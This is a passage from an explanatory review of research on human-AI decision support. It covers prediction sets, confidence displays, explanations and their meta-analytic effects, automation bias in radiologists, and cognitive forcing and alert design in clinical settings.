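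4. For a new picture, list every answer whose score is no higher than the cutoff.

If the cutoff is 0.85, the list contains every answer with a probability of at least 15 percent. If the classifier rates a picture as 50 percent car, 30 percent truck, 12 percent boat and 8 percent bus, the list is "car, truck".

This works because, if new pictures resemble the old ones, the score of a new picture's right answer is equally likely to have any rank among the 121 scores. It therefore has a 109 in 121 chance, or about 90 percent, of being among the lowest 109 and making the list. This is true even if the classifier's probabilities are not calibrated. But the 90 percent is again an average over all pictures, so the lists could contain the right answer for nearly every clear picture and for far fewer blurred ones. The guarantee also no longer holds if the pictures change.

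Allowing fewer misses makes the lists longer and the choice harder. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez developed a method that learns from people's choices to find the best balance. It assumes that someone who picks the right answer from a long list would also pick it from any shorter list that still contains it. One response therefore gives information about many possible cutoffs, and a round of testing takes about seven responses instead of 120. Nobody can check this assumption directly, but participants were more accurate with shorter lists, except on very easy pictures.

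The main experiment had 2,751 participants, who made 194,407 predictions. People alone were right 76.0 percent of the time and the classifier 84.8 percent. At every cutoff worth considering, participants did better when they had to choose from the list than in a version where they could also choose "Other" and give an answer that was not on it.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (2024) offers an explanation. When participants could answer outside the list, they found the right answer to pictures whose list had missed it, but they more often gave a wrong answer when the list contained the right one. Some of those wrong answers may have been on the list, so banning outside answers would not have prevented them.

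These participants were ordinary people looking at distorted pictures, and they had no information that the classifier lacked, but a doctor might. If the right diagnosis is missing from the list, a strict system forces her to give a wrong one even when she knows better. With a 10 percent miss rate, this could affect up to one patient in ten. She also could no longer ignore the advice, which makes it harder to call the system decision support. A hospital could keep the "Other" option and ask the doctor to state what she knows that the system does not, though this experiment did not test that.

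A list is also hard to combine with a threshold. A doctor who sees "pneumonia or clot" can't tell whether the risk of a clot is 15 percent or 45 percent. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that the best way to use a prediction set is not fully defined, whereas a calibrated probability can be used directly to weigh the consequences of each choice. Lists seem better suited to naming what is in a picture than to deciding whether to treat someone.

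### Leaving out what is uncertain

Some systems show an output only if its probability is high enough. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested software that reads notes about a child and underlines behaviour that matches the criteria for autism. It suggests a diagnosis based on the number and kind of matches. The clinician can move a slider to set the minimum probability for a match, for example 30 percent for a lenient reading and 70 percent for a strict one. The screen shows no probabilities, so on the strict setting a sentence at 69 percent looks the same as one at 2 percent.

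The slider partly makes up for this. If moving it slightly changes the suggested diagnosis, the clinician can tell that the case is borderline.

In the experiment, 21 clinicians made 84 decisions, half of them with the software. They were right 57 percent of the time with it and 67 percent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their confidence was high whether the software's suggestion was right or wrong. Clinicians still in training were never right when the suggestion was wrong, but the reported percentages imply there were only four such decisions. Leroy and colleagues did not test a version that showed the probabilities, so their results do not show whether numbers would have made the clinicians more cautious.

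### What a language model's wording leaves out

A language model writes its answer piece by piece, and at each step it calculates a probability for every possible next piece. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the letter it picks can serve as a measure of its confidence. The reader usually sees only the answer and an explanation, which may sound equally certain whether that probability is 55 or 95 percent.

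*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) compares three models' internal confidence with how confident people were in the models' answers after reading their explanations. The internal confidence was a better guide to whether an answer was right. The researchers then chose explanations with less certain wording when the model's internal confidence was lower. This narrowed the gap for all three models, although people's confidence was still generally less well calibrated than the models' own.

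Expressing doubt in words can therefore work if there is a reliable way to determine when to do it. However, the experiment measured what people believed about the answers, and Zhang and colleagues found that better-placed trust does not always lead to better decisions.

A model's internal confidence is also an imperfect guide to whether its answer is right. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* collects results from 2024 and 2025 papers, where AUROC values for realistic factual questions mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85. At an AUROC of 0.80, a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen right one about one time in five. Newer models may do better.

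When a model can only partly tell its right answers from its wrong ones, withholding the doubtful answers also withholds many right ones. According to *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, a model that is wrong 25 percent of the time would have to withhold more than half of its right answers to cut its error rate to 5 percent. Out of 100 answers, 75 of them right, it might give 37 right and two wrong, and withhold 38 right and 23 wrong. Most leading models rarely refuse to answer and make more errors as a result. For a doctor who can check the answers, marking the doubtful ones may be more useful than withholding them, because she can still use those that are right.

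### What the pooled result can show

These averages lie behind the null result for confidence displays in Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis.

| | Confidence shown (101 results) | Confidence not shown (269 results) |
|---|---|---|
| Team compared with the better of the two | −0.12 (−0.31 to 0.07) | −0.29 (−0.50 to −0.08) |
| Team compared with person alone | 0.59 (0.47 to 0.71) | 0.66 (0.52 to 0.81) |

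In the first row, the intervals overlap widely, and the difference between −0.12 and −0.29 may be due to chance. Only the interval for "not shown" excludes zero, but that does not establish that showing confidence removes the loss against the better of the two. In the second row, the teams without a confidence display did slightly better.

Given these figures, adding a confidence display is unlikely to bring a large gain in most settings. The figures are weak evidence about any particular display, because Vaccaro and colleagues recorded only whether participants saw the AI's confidence, so a well-calibrated percentage counted the same as a badly calibrated label. The comparison is also between experiments that differed in other ways, including their tasks and participants, and the researchers did not preregister it.

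The average may also combine situations where a confidence display helps with situations where it cannot. The AI alone was better than the person alone in 249 of the 370 results. In many of those experiments, as in the income task, people may have had no better basis for a decision when the AI's confidence was low. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers pay less attention to confidence displays and more to matters such as how people and AI divide the work. That seems sensible for tasks like these, but less so when the person has information of her own.

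Deferral uses the confidence figures without showing them to the person. Vaccaro and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment by Hemmer and colleagues that divided images between a model and a person in this way. The team was right 84 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for people alone and 75 percent for the model alone. Unlike Zhang and colleagues' participants, the people in this experiment did not have to interpret a percentage.

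## When do explanations improve decisions?

A confidence figure shows how often the system is right about similar cases, but it doesn't give reasons for the answer in this case. Designers therefore often add an explanation, hoping that people will follow good advice and notice bad advice.

### Four explanations of one refused loan

In an invented example, Ana asks her bank for a loan of 12,000 euros. The bank's system estimates her risk of default at 30 percent, compared with 12 percent for the average applicant, and recommends refusing the loan. The system could show the loan officer any of four kinds of explanation.

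| Kind | What the loan officer might see |
|---|---|
| Feature attribution | "Average risk 12%. Existing debts +11, four months in current job +9, no missed payments −2. Total 30%." |
| Counterfactual | "For a loan of 8,000 euros, the recommendation would be to approve." |
| Similar examples | Five past borrowers with comparable debts and jobs, two of whom defaulted |
| Written reasons | "Her debts are high for her income, and someone so new in a job could easily lose it." |

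When the model is a simple weighted sum, the attributions come directly from the weights. If every extra 1,000 euros of debt adds half a percentage point and Ana owes 22,000 euros more than the average applicant, her debts add 11 points. More complex models have no such weights. A method called LIME approximates them with a weighted sum, which it fits by changing the inputs slightly and recording how the prediction changes. For an image, feature attribution usually produces a heat map, which colours the areas that influenced the prediction most.

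An explanation is *faithful* if it reflects how the system reached its answer. A language model's written reasons may not be faithful, because the model can produce a sensible argument that played no part in the prediction.

None of the four explanations shows whether Ana will repay. But if the officer knows that she cleared her debts last week, he can see from the feature attribution that 11 of the 30 percentage points come from outdated information. This gives him a good reason to depart from the recommendation, one he would not have had from the 30 percent figure alone.

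### The average gain is small

Haag (2026) pooled 33 experiments from 27 articles in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, where XAI means explainable AI. Participants in all the experiments chose between fixed answers, such as whether a review was genuine or fake. Haag compared people who received advice with an explanation to people who had no support and to people who received advice without an explanation.

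| Comparison | Participants | Hedges' g (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Explained advice against no support | 4,589 | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) |
| Explained advice against advice alone | 7,706 | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) |

Most of the benefit of explained advice comes from the advice rather than the explanation. If people's scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, explained advice raises the average by about five points over no support, but by about one point over the same advice without an explanation.

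Even that one point may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, which rises, for example, when researchers do not say how they assigned people to groups or when they drop participants afterwards. The gain from adding explanations was 0.05 in studies with a low risk of bias, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in those with a high risk. Without the high-risk studies, the average gain fell to 0.07, and its interval included zero. The comparison with people who had no support showed no such pattern, so weak methods seem to have inflated the apparent value of explanations more than that of advice.

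Haag also compared three kinds of explanation, each against advice alone. The gain was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, differences that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.49). The kinds may still differ, since the interval for counterfactuals is wide, from −0.26 to 0.21. Haag suggests that the fit between explanation and task matters more than the kind of explanation. For instance, a counterfactual could help someone learn how a process responds to changes but distract someone who only has to sort cases quickly.

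### Why the pooled results differ

In their 2024 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no significant difference. In their 2026 meta-analysis, which covers only generative AI, they found larger gains over the person alone when the AI provided explanations (p = 0.002). These findings are compatible with the small gain Haag found because the reviews made different comparisons.

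Haag compared groups within the same experiment that did the same task and received the same kind of advice. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) compared separate experiments, as they did for confidence displays, and other differences between those experiments can hide a small effect. Even their overall averages were uncertain by about ±0.10 for augmentation and ±0.16 for synergy, so a real gain of 0.09 from explanations would be hard to detect.

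Gains can also differ between separate experiments for reasons other than explanations. In the 2026 data, online workers paid by the task gained less from AI than other participants did. If researchers who tested explanations recruited fewer of these workers, gains would be larger in their experiments even if the explanations had no effect.

Explanations from generative AI may also be more useful than older ones. A heat map adds little to a doctor's knowledge of a disease, but a paragraph on why two drugs are dangerous together may teach her something she can use immediately. This would improve her decision compared with working alone, but would not necessarily help her catch the AI's mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues report an association with explanations only for augmentation, not for synergy.

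### More persuasive, right or wrong

In many early experiments, the AI was far more accurate than the participants. On one task with fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51 percent of the time, people who received the AI's advice with explanations were right 75 percent of the time, and the AI alone was right 87 percent of the time. An explanation that only made people agree with the AI more often would have raised their scores.

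*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) therefore used questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people were. Its 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. Some saw the AI's answer and confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which highlighted influential words in the reviews or gave a short written argument for the logic questions.

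On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82 percent of the time and the AI 84 percent. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89 percent of the time, and those who also saw the words it highlighted as an explanation were right 88 percent of the time. On all three tasks, people working with the AI were more accurate than either alone, but adding explanations made no significant difference to their accuracy.

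The overall scores combined two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Suppose the AI is right about 84 of 100 reviews. If an explanation raises people's accuracy on those 84 from 95 to 96 percent, they gain 0.84 correct answers. If it lowers their accuracy on the other 16 from 60 to 55 percent, they lose 0.8. Their total barely changes, but they catch fewer of the AI's mistakes.

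For the book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by about 5 percent when the AI was wrong. Most people could judge those reviews correctly by themselves, and participants learned after every answer whether they had been right. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people found the AI's explanations less convincing after seeing it make obvious mistakes.

Bansal and colleagues also tested a display that highlighted evidence for both possible answers when the AI's confidence was below about 89 percent. Participants agreed with the AI less often in these cases, but their final decisions were no more accurate. Doubting the AI helps only if the person then finds the right answer, and the highlights may not have helped with that.

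Highlights chosen by a person instead of the AI did not significantly improve accuracy either. But on the beer reviews, 70 percent of participants who saw them called the AI's assistance useful, compared with 57 percent of those who saw only the AI's confidence. A hospital that chooses an explanation because its doctors find it useful could therefore end up with no better decisions.

An experiment that includes only correct advice cannot show whether explanations also lead people to accept wrong advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explained advice, but the advice was correct in every case, so explanations that only made participants more likely to follow it would have improved their accuracy.

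### Heat maps from a biased model

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether explanations help clinicians recognize a faulty system. They showed 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure. For each patient, the clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause.

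Each clinician saw some cases without AI, some with predictions from a standard model and some with predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model predicted a high chance of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. About half the clinicians also saw heat maps of the X-rays. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that the heat maps drew attention to irrelevant features the biased models were using, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

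Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0 percent of the time. The table shows the change from that figure in percentage points.

| | Prediction alone | Prediction with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased models, clinicians who saw heat maps lost about two points less than those who did not, but the difference could be due to chance (the interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better). The heat maps therefore did not make the biased advice more persuasive, contrary to what Bansal and colleagues' results might have suggested. But they did not prevent most of the loss, even though they showed the models' flaw.

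Sarah Jabbour told Malcom and Smith that clinicians have to understand what an explanation communicates. This is difficult with a heat map, because it shows which areas of an image influenced the model but not what the model inferred from them. A coloured patch on the lung is equally consistent with a correct or an incorrect diagnosis of pneumonia. A patch on the bones is more suspicious, but the diagnosis could still be right, and a clinician who rejects it has to start again from the X-ray.

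Heat maps also added little for neurosurgeons. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5 percent of the time alone, 87.7 percent with the AI's prediction and 88.5 percent with both the prediction and a heat map. The increase from adding the heat map was not significant.

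Feature attributions may be more useful to the people who build or approve a system than to the people who use it. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care. Inspection showed that one of its strong predictors was a visit from a priest. Such visits often precede death, so the model could score well on old records and then fail at a hospital where priests visit everyone. A developer who sees this can remove the feature before any doctor uses the model. A doctor looking at one prediction for one patient has much less information for spotting the problem.

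### When checking costs less than solving

People sometimes accept wrong advice because finding the mistake would take too much effort. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested this idea in five experiments with 731 online participants. Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to, and a simulated AI that was right 80 percent of the time suggested answers. In a pilot study, people working without the AI were right about 84 percent of the time.

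Some participants saw only the suggested exit, while others also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the route passed through a wall. A participant could therefore check the suggestion by following the route, without solving the maze.

The drawn route reduced overreliance in the hard mazes, which had 50 rows and 50 columns. It made no detectable difference in the easy mazes (10 by 10) or the medium ones (25 by 25), although Vasconcelos and colleagues had predicted a benefit in the medium ones. When they gave the same route in words ("left, up, right" and so on), people overrelied about as much as with no explanation.

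A simple calculation shows why. Let *p* be the chance that the AI is right, *L* the loss from a wrong answer, *S* the effort of solving the maze and *C* the effort of checking the route, all in the same units. If solving and checking always work, the expected costs are:

- accepting the advice: (1 − *p*) × *L*
- solving the maze alone: *S*
- checking, then solving if the advice is wrong: *C* + (1 − *p*) × *S*

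Suppose the advice has a probability *p* = 0.8 of being right. A hard maze takes five minutes to solve, and a wrong answer is as bad as losing 20 minutes. Accepting the advice loses an average of 0.2 × 20 = 4 minutes, and solving the maze alone takes 5. If a drawn route takes one minute to check, checking takes an average of 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 2 minutes, including the time to solve the maze when the advice is wrong, so checking loses the least time. If written directions take four and a half minutes to follow, checking takes an average of 5.5 minutes, so accepting loses the least time and the person will overrely. An easy maze takes only half a minute to solve, so people have little reason to accept advice blindly, with or without an explanation.

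Raising *L* also reduced overreliance, as predicted. In another of the experiments, participants accepted wrong advice less often when each correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent.

The calculation also suggests that people have less reason to check a more accurate system. If the AI is right 99 percent of the time, accepting its advice carries a loss of 0.2, while checking even the drawn route carries a loss of 1.05. A person would then check only if a mistake were at least several times as bad.

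Vasconcelos and colleagues also made the mistakes easier to see by turning the route blue after it crossed a wall. Nobody in this group accepted a wrong suggestion. The group had only 15 people, who each saw about three wrong suggestions, but the result suggests that overreliance can disappear when a mistake is impossible to miss. Mistakes were unusually easy to see in the mazes because every wrong suggestion crossed a wall and no right one did, and a wrong diagnosis seldom comes with such a clear sign.

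### What lets a person see the mistake

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, propose that an explanation produces synergy only to the extent that it helps people verify the answer. For example, checking that a route drawn through a maze avoids the walls is quicker than solving the maze. In their account, the explanation does not have to be faithful, because a route is equally easy to check whether the AI found it by searching or guessed the exit and drew the route afterwards.

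Even a weak system can help if people can check its answers. Fok and Weld imagine a person who classifies 80 percent of images correctly and an AI that classifies 10 percent correctly. If the person can always recognize when the AI is right, she accepts those answers and classifies the rest herself. Together they classify 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 82 percent of images correctly. If she had no way to check the AI's answers, she would do best to ignore them.

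Highlighted text can help people check an answer on one question and be useless on another. Suppose a system gives Ulm as Albert Einstein's birthplace and highlights a supporting sentence in a trusted encyclopedia. A reader can confirm the answer from that sentence alone. Now suppose the system labels a film review positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects, but the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible. Someone who reads only the highlighted words will accept the wrong answer. To find the mistake, they have to read the whole review, which they would have had to do without the system.

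Fok and Weld expect comparisons to be harder to check as well. If a system recommends the nearest of three exits, a route to that exit does not show that the other two are farther away. A person would need the shortest route to each exit. Similarly, a doctor who sees only the evidence for pneumonia can't tell whether a blood clot would explain the symptoms better.

Checking an explanation may also be able to show that an answer is right but not that it is wrong. If an AI says that a maze has a way out and gives a route that goes through a wall, the explanation is wrong, but another route may still exist. When the AI is right for a bad reason, a person who rejects its answer because of that reason makes a mistake she would have avoided by ignoring the explanation.

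Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier experiments. They judged that explanations allowed people to verify the answer in five, and all five showed synergy. Of the other 24, 21 showed no synergy. In the remaining three, people also achieved synergy with the AI's answers and confidence alone, so the explanations may have contributed nothing. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld made these judgments after the results were published, and five successes are few. Tasks with easily checked answers may also suit teams for other reasons.

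Many decisions in this field depend on forecasts, which nobody can fully verify in advance. No explanation can prove that Ana will default or that a prisoner will reoffend, because the outcome depends partly on future events. The loan officer can check the facts behind Ana's 30 percent risk of default, such as her debts, but even if the explanation has no factual errors, the officer cannot know whether she will default.

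### Reasons written by a language model

A language model's written explanations can include checkable claims, but the reader has to know enough to check them. MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* describes an experiment in which non-experts and primary care clinicians diagnosed skin diseases with AI that explained its advice in different ways. The non-experts became more accurate, largely because they deferred to the system. They trusted a language model's explanations, right or wrong, and found vague or generic ones more convincing. Wrong advice did not mislead the clinicians in the same way.

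The verifiability account may explain the difference. If the model writes that a mole has an irregular border, a clinician can look at the photograph and disagree, but someone who has never learned what counts as irregular has to rely on the model. A vague reason such as "the appearance is consistent with a benign lesion" gives neither of them anything specific to check, so it contains nothing that could make a reader doubt the advice.

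Letting people ask questions may help. In one experiment on Fok and Weld's list, people who answered multiple-choice questions about long texts did not achieve synergy when they received a fixed written argument. In two other multiple-choice experiments, people could interact with the AI's explanations, and both teams achieved synergy. The experiments also differed in other ways, so interaction may not explain the difference. Asking questions also takes time, and a model can generate more false statements to support a wrong answer.

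A cited source makes an answer easier to check only if the reader can quickly find the supporting passage. Suppose a model recommends a dose of apixaban for the woman with pneumonia and cites a 90-page guideline. The doctor may need as long to find the relevant rule as she would have without the model. If the screen shows the guideline's two sentences on patients with weak kidneys, she can compare them with the recommended dose in seconds. She still has to know whether the patient's kidney test is up to date, because a correctly quoted rule can support the wrong dose if the test result is old.

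Contradictions in an AI's answer can reveal a mistake even when the reader has no source to check the answer against. If one sentence calls a patient's kidneys healthy and another lowers her dose because they are weak, at least one is wrong, and the doctor knows to check the test result. Consistency is much weaker evidence that an answer is right, because a model that starts from an outdated test can argue consistently for the wrong dose.

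## What makes people check advice, and does the habit last?

An explanation that is easy to check helps only people who check it. Researchers test how often trained people do this by deliberately giving them wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. They believed a new AI product had suggested a rating for each one, but the researchers had made up the suggestions. The first ten were correct, which Sánchez says served to make the system credible. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

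| Radiologists | Rated correctly after right advice | Rated correctly after wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The gap between the columns combines the help from right advice with the harm from wrong advice, so it overstates the harm. A wrong rating also does not always mean a missed cancer, because BI-RADS has several categories.

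Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, measured the harm more directly. Ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI system. On the 14 cancers the system missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71 percent to 39 percent. An eye tracker also recorded slightly fewer fixations per second on these cases (0.44 compared with 0.47).

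However, when the system marked something suspicious in women without cancer, the readers cleared 39 percent of them, up from 21 percent when working alone. They seem to have dismissed false marks fairly easily but taken the absence of a mark as reassurance. They may instead have recalled fewer women in the second round, with AI, whether or not they had cancer, which would also have lowered sensitivity and raised specificity. All the readers worked without AI first, so the order could have contributed too.

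Experience protects people against wrong advice more in some experiments than in others. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, inexperienced readers called 19 of 30 scans unremarkable when they read alone, but only 7 of 30 when the AI marked a false aneurysm. Very experienced readers called 19 of 30 unremarkable both times. AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider* reports that radiologists in a study from Milan followed deliberately wrong advice on mammograms in about a third of cases.

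The 2026 autism study is much weaker evidence. Clinicians were right in 62.5 percent of 32 decisions when the software's suggestion was right and 40 percent of 10 decisions when it was wrong, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The wrong suggestions also concerned just two children, whose cases may have been harder. Leroy and colleagues report that three of six clinicians were right about one of these children without the software, and two of six were right with it. The researchers had accidentally left a sentence in that child's notes saying he had autism, and most of the clinicians who used the software still followed its suggestion that he did not.

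### When the patients' outcomes contradict the advice

Radiologists in these experiments did not learn whether they had been right, but doctors in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) got feedback after every patient. Across two experiments, 223 doctors imagined treating 60 patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. For each patient, the doctor decided whether to give the drug and then saw whether the patient recovered.

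The patients' labels were unrelated to recovery. In the first experiment, 70 percent of patients with either label recovered if they got the drug and 20 percent if they did not. In the second, the drug was useless, and 70 percent recovered with or without it. At the end, the doctors rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100 for each kind of patient. The correct rating was the difference between the recovery rates with and without the drug.

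| | Drug that works | Useless drug |
|---|---|---|
| "Highly sensitive" patients who got the drug | 89% | 78% |
| "Less sensitive" patients who got the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness for "highly sensitive" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness for "less sensitive" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both | 50 | 0 |

The doctors' own decisions helped make the labels look right. With the drug that worked, the average doctor treated about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and 17 of the others. About 19 patients in the first group would then recover, compared with 14 in the second, because more of the first group got the drug. A doctor who counted only recoveries would conclude that the AI had sorted the patients well. The same thing can happen in a hospital whenever doctors use advice to decide whom to treat.

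Among treated patients, about 70 percent recovered under either label, as a doctor could have found by comparing the two groups. To learn whether the drug worked at all, a doctor also needed untreated patients, but the average doctor left only three "highly sensitive" patients untreated. This is understandable, because withholding a promising drug just to test a label would be hard to justify. In the second experiment, though, doctors left about 19 "less sensitive" patients untreated, and about 13 of them recovered anyway. The doctors still rated the drug at 47 for these patients.

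Some doctors may have read "effectiveness" as the share of treated patients who recover. That would explain ratings near 70 for a useless drug, but not why the ratings differed between the two labels. The participants were online volunteers who said they were doctors, and they knew nothing about the patients beyond the label. Vinas and colleagues did not tell them whether the AI had been validated, and think most participants probably assumed it had.

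### Making people think before they accept advice

Warnings alone may not be enough to make people check advice. The review *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* reports that clinicians reading chest X-rays followed wrong advice even after hearing that the system was unreliable. Cognitive forcing instead changes the steps a person must take before accepting advice. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, and *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) gives checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" as examples.

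In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such steps with 199 online participants. Each question showed a photograph of a meal. Participants had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 percent of the time and suggested replacements, with estimates of how much carbohydrate each would save and how similar it would taste.

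Some participants immediately saw the AI's suggestion and explanation, in some cases with its confidence. Others first had to give their own answer, wait 30 seconds while the AI supposedly processed the image, or click a button to see the suggestion. Results did not differ significantly among these three forcing steps, so the table combines them.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing step |
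|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong pick | – | 64% | 48% |
| Whole replacement right, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |

Forcing clearly reduced overreliance, but it did not make people more accurate overall. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so a gain of 19 percentage points on those questions should have raised overall accuracy by almost five points. It rose by only one, so participants must have done about five points worse when the AI was right (roughly 67 percent instead of 72). Vasconcelos and colleagues also describe forcing as reducing reliance on both correct and incorrect advice.

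If both changes were the same with other systems, forcing would improve accuracy only where the system is wrong more than about 21 percent of the time. With a system that is wrong 10 percent of the time, people would gain 1.9 percentage points of accuracy and lose 4.5. This is a rough estimate from rounded figures, but it suggests reserving forcing for decisions where the system is unreliable or where following wrong advice does much more harm than rejecting right advice. Buçinca and colleagues also suggest using it only in the few cases where it is likely to help.

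The researchers split participants by need for cognition, which is how much someone enjoys mental effort, and concluded that forcing mostly helped those who scored high. When the AI was wrong, high scorers chose the whole replacement correctly more often with forcing (11 percent) than without it (2 percent), while the rise for low scorers, from 3 to 6 percent, was not significant. But the gain in picking the ingredient was almost as large for low scorers (17 points) as for high scorers (21). A significant result in only one group does not establish that the groups differ, so the evidence that forcing widens the gap between them is weak.

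Participants found the forcing steps more complex, by 0.3 points on a five-point scale. On average, they wanted to use the system only slightly less, and the difference was not significant, though later papers often say that people disliked the steps. Participants with a high need for cognition did like and trust the steps less, even though they gained the most from them. A hospital that surveys its staff could therefore drop a step that works. In *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* (Communications of the ACM), the researcher Riva expects professionals in fields such as health care and law to be more willing than consumers to tolerate such friction.

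Results from other tasks are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people on the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three forcing steps failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people with a low need for cognition. Another approach is to explain only part of a suggested solution, so that people have to work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested this with 264 people finding the shortest path through a network and 210 correcting spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with none, but full explanations reduced it more, perhaps because partial ones make the advice harder to check.

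### Advice on request

One of Buçinca and colleagues' three steps was to hide the advice until the person asked for it. People who choose to see advice may pay more attention to it, and those who already know the answer can continue without it. There is little other evidence on giving advice only on request. Of the 370 results in the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, only eight came from systems that worked this way.

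People who do not know they are wrong have no reason to ask for advice. The doctor who copied warfarin from an old list thought the order was routine, and the Nairobi clinical officer thought the baby had a cold. Both mistakes call for a system that gives advice without being asked. Advice on request seems better suited to questions where people usually know they are unsure, such as a dose for a patient with weak kidneys.

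### Evidence for and against each option

After a 30-second wait, the system still recommends one answer and gives reasons for it. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) proposes leaving out the recommendation. In what Miller calls evaluative AI, the system helps the person rule out unlikely options. The person then picks an option to examine, and the system shows the evidence for and against it.

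Miller's example is a skin lesion with seven possible diagnoses. The system highlights the three most likely: melanoma, basal cell carcinoma (a common skin cancer that seldom spreads) and actinic keratosis (a rough patch caused by sunlight). The doctor asks about basal cell carcinoma. The lesion's location on the back, its colour, some scarring and occasional bleeding support that diagnosis, while its asymmetric shape, itching and recent change of colour count against it. The doctor can then ask the same about melanoma, or compare the two directly.

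The case for this design rests on research into how experts decide. Miller cites a 2003 study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who fixated on one explanation did poorly, and those who kept an open mind did not do much better. The trainees who made the best decisions quickly settled on an explanation and then looked for evidence against it. Miller also objects to treating intuition as an error for interfaces to suppress, because experts often use it to find good options quickly. Showing doctors evidence against their own first idea makes use of their intuition and then tests it.

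When a system lists evidence, the user still has to weigh it. Suppose a doctor thinks two diagnoses equally likely, and three findings are each 1.5 times as common with the first, while a fourth is six times as common with the second. If the findings are independent, the odds of the first diagnosis are 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 ÷ 6, or about 0.56 to 1, a probability of 36 percent. The second diagnosis is more likely, even though three of the four findings favour the first. The system could show these weights, but it would then come close to making a recommendation.

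Miller's paper proposes the design but does not test it. Bansal and colleagues tested a fairly similar design, which displayed evidence for both answers, and people who used it were no more accurate. However, it did not let them choose which option to explore, and most participants were not experts. Miller's design has the drawback that examining several options takes time. It also withholds the system's best answer, which is a disadvantage when the system is much more accurate than the person. Miller accepts that recommendations may still be the best choice for decisions made at scale.

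### Fewer and better-targeted alerts

Designers can also make systems interrupt people less often. In a 2006 review, van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49 and 96 percent of drug safety alerts. Most of those alerts may have been irrelevant, so a high override rate does not show that the clinicians were careless. But people who dismiss alerts all day may also dismiss one that matters, a problem known as alert fatigue.

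Suppose that 10 of 1,000 prescriptions are dangerous. A sensitive system flags nine of these and 10 percent of the 990 safe ones, so 8 percent of its 108 alerts are real. A stricter version flags seven of the dangerous prescriptions and 1 percent of the safe ones, so 41 percent of its about 17 alerts are real. If doctors read 30 percent of the sensitive system's alerts, they catch about three dangerous prescriptions. They catch more with the stricter version if they read at least 39 percent of its alerts, and between five and six if they read 80 percent.

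People may still ignore alerts that are better targeted. In the Kenyan trial, clinical officers ignored almost a quarter of the red alerts that physicians later examined, although the physicians approved of most of the advice.

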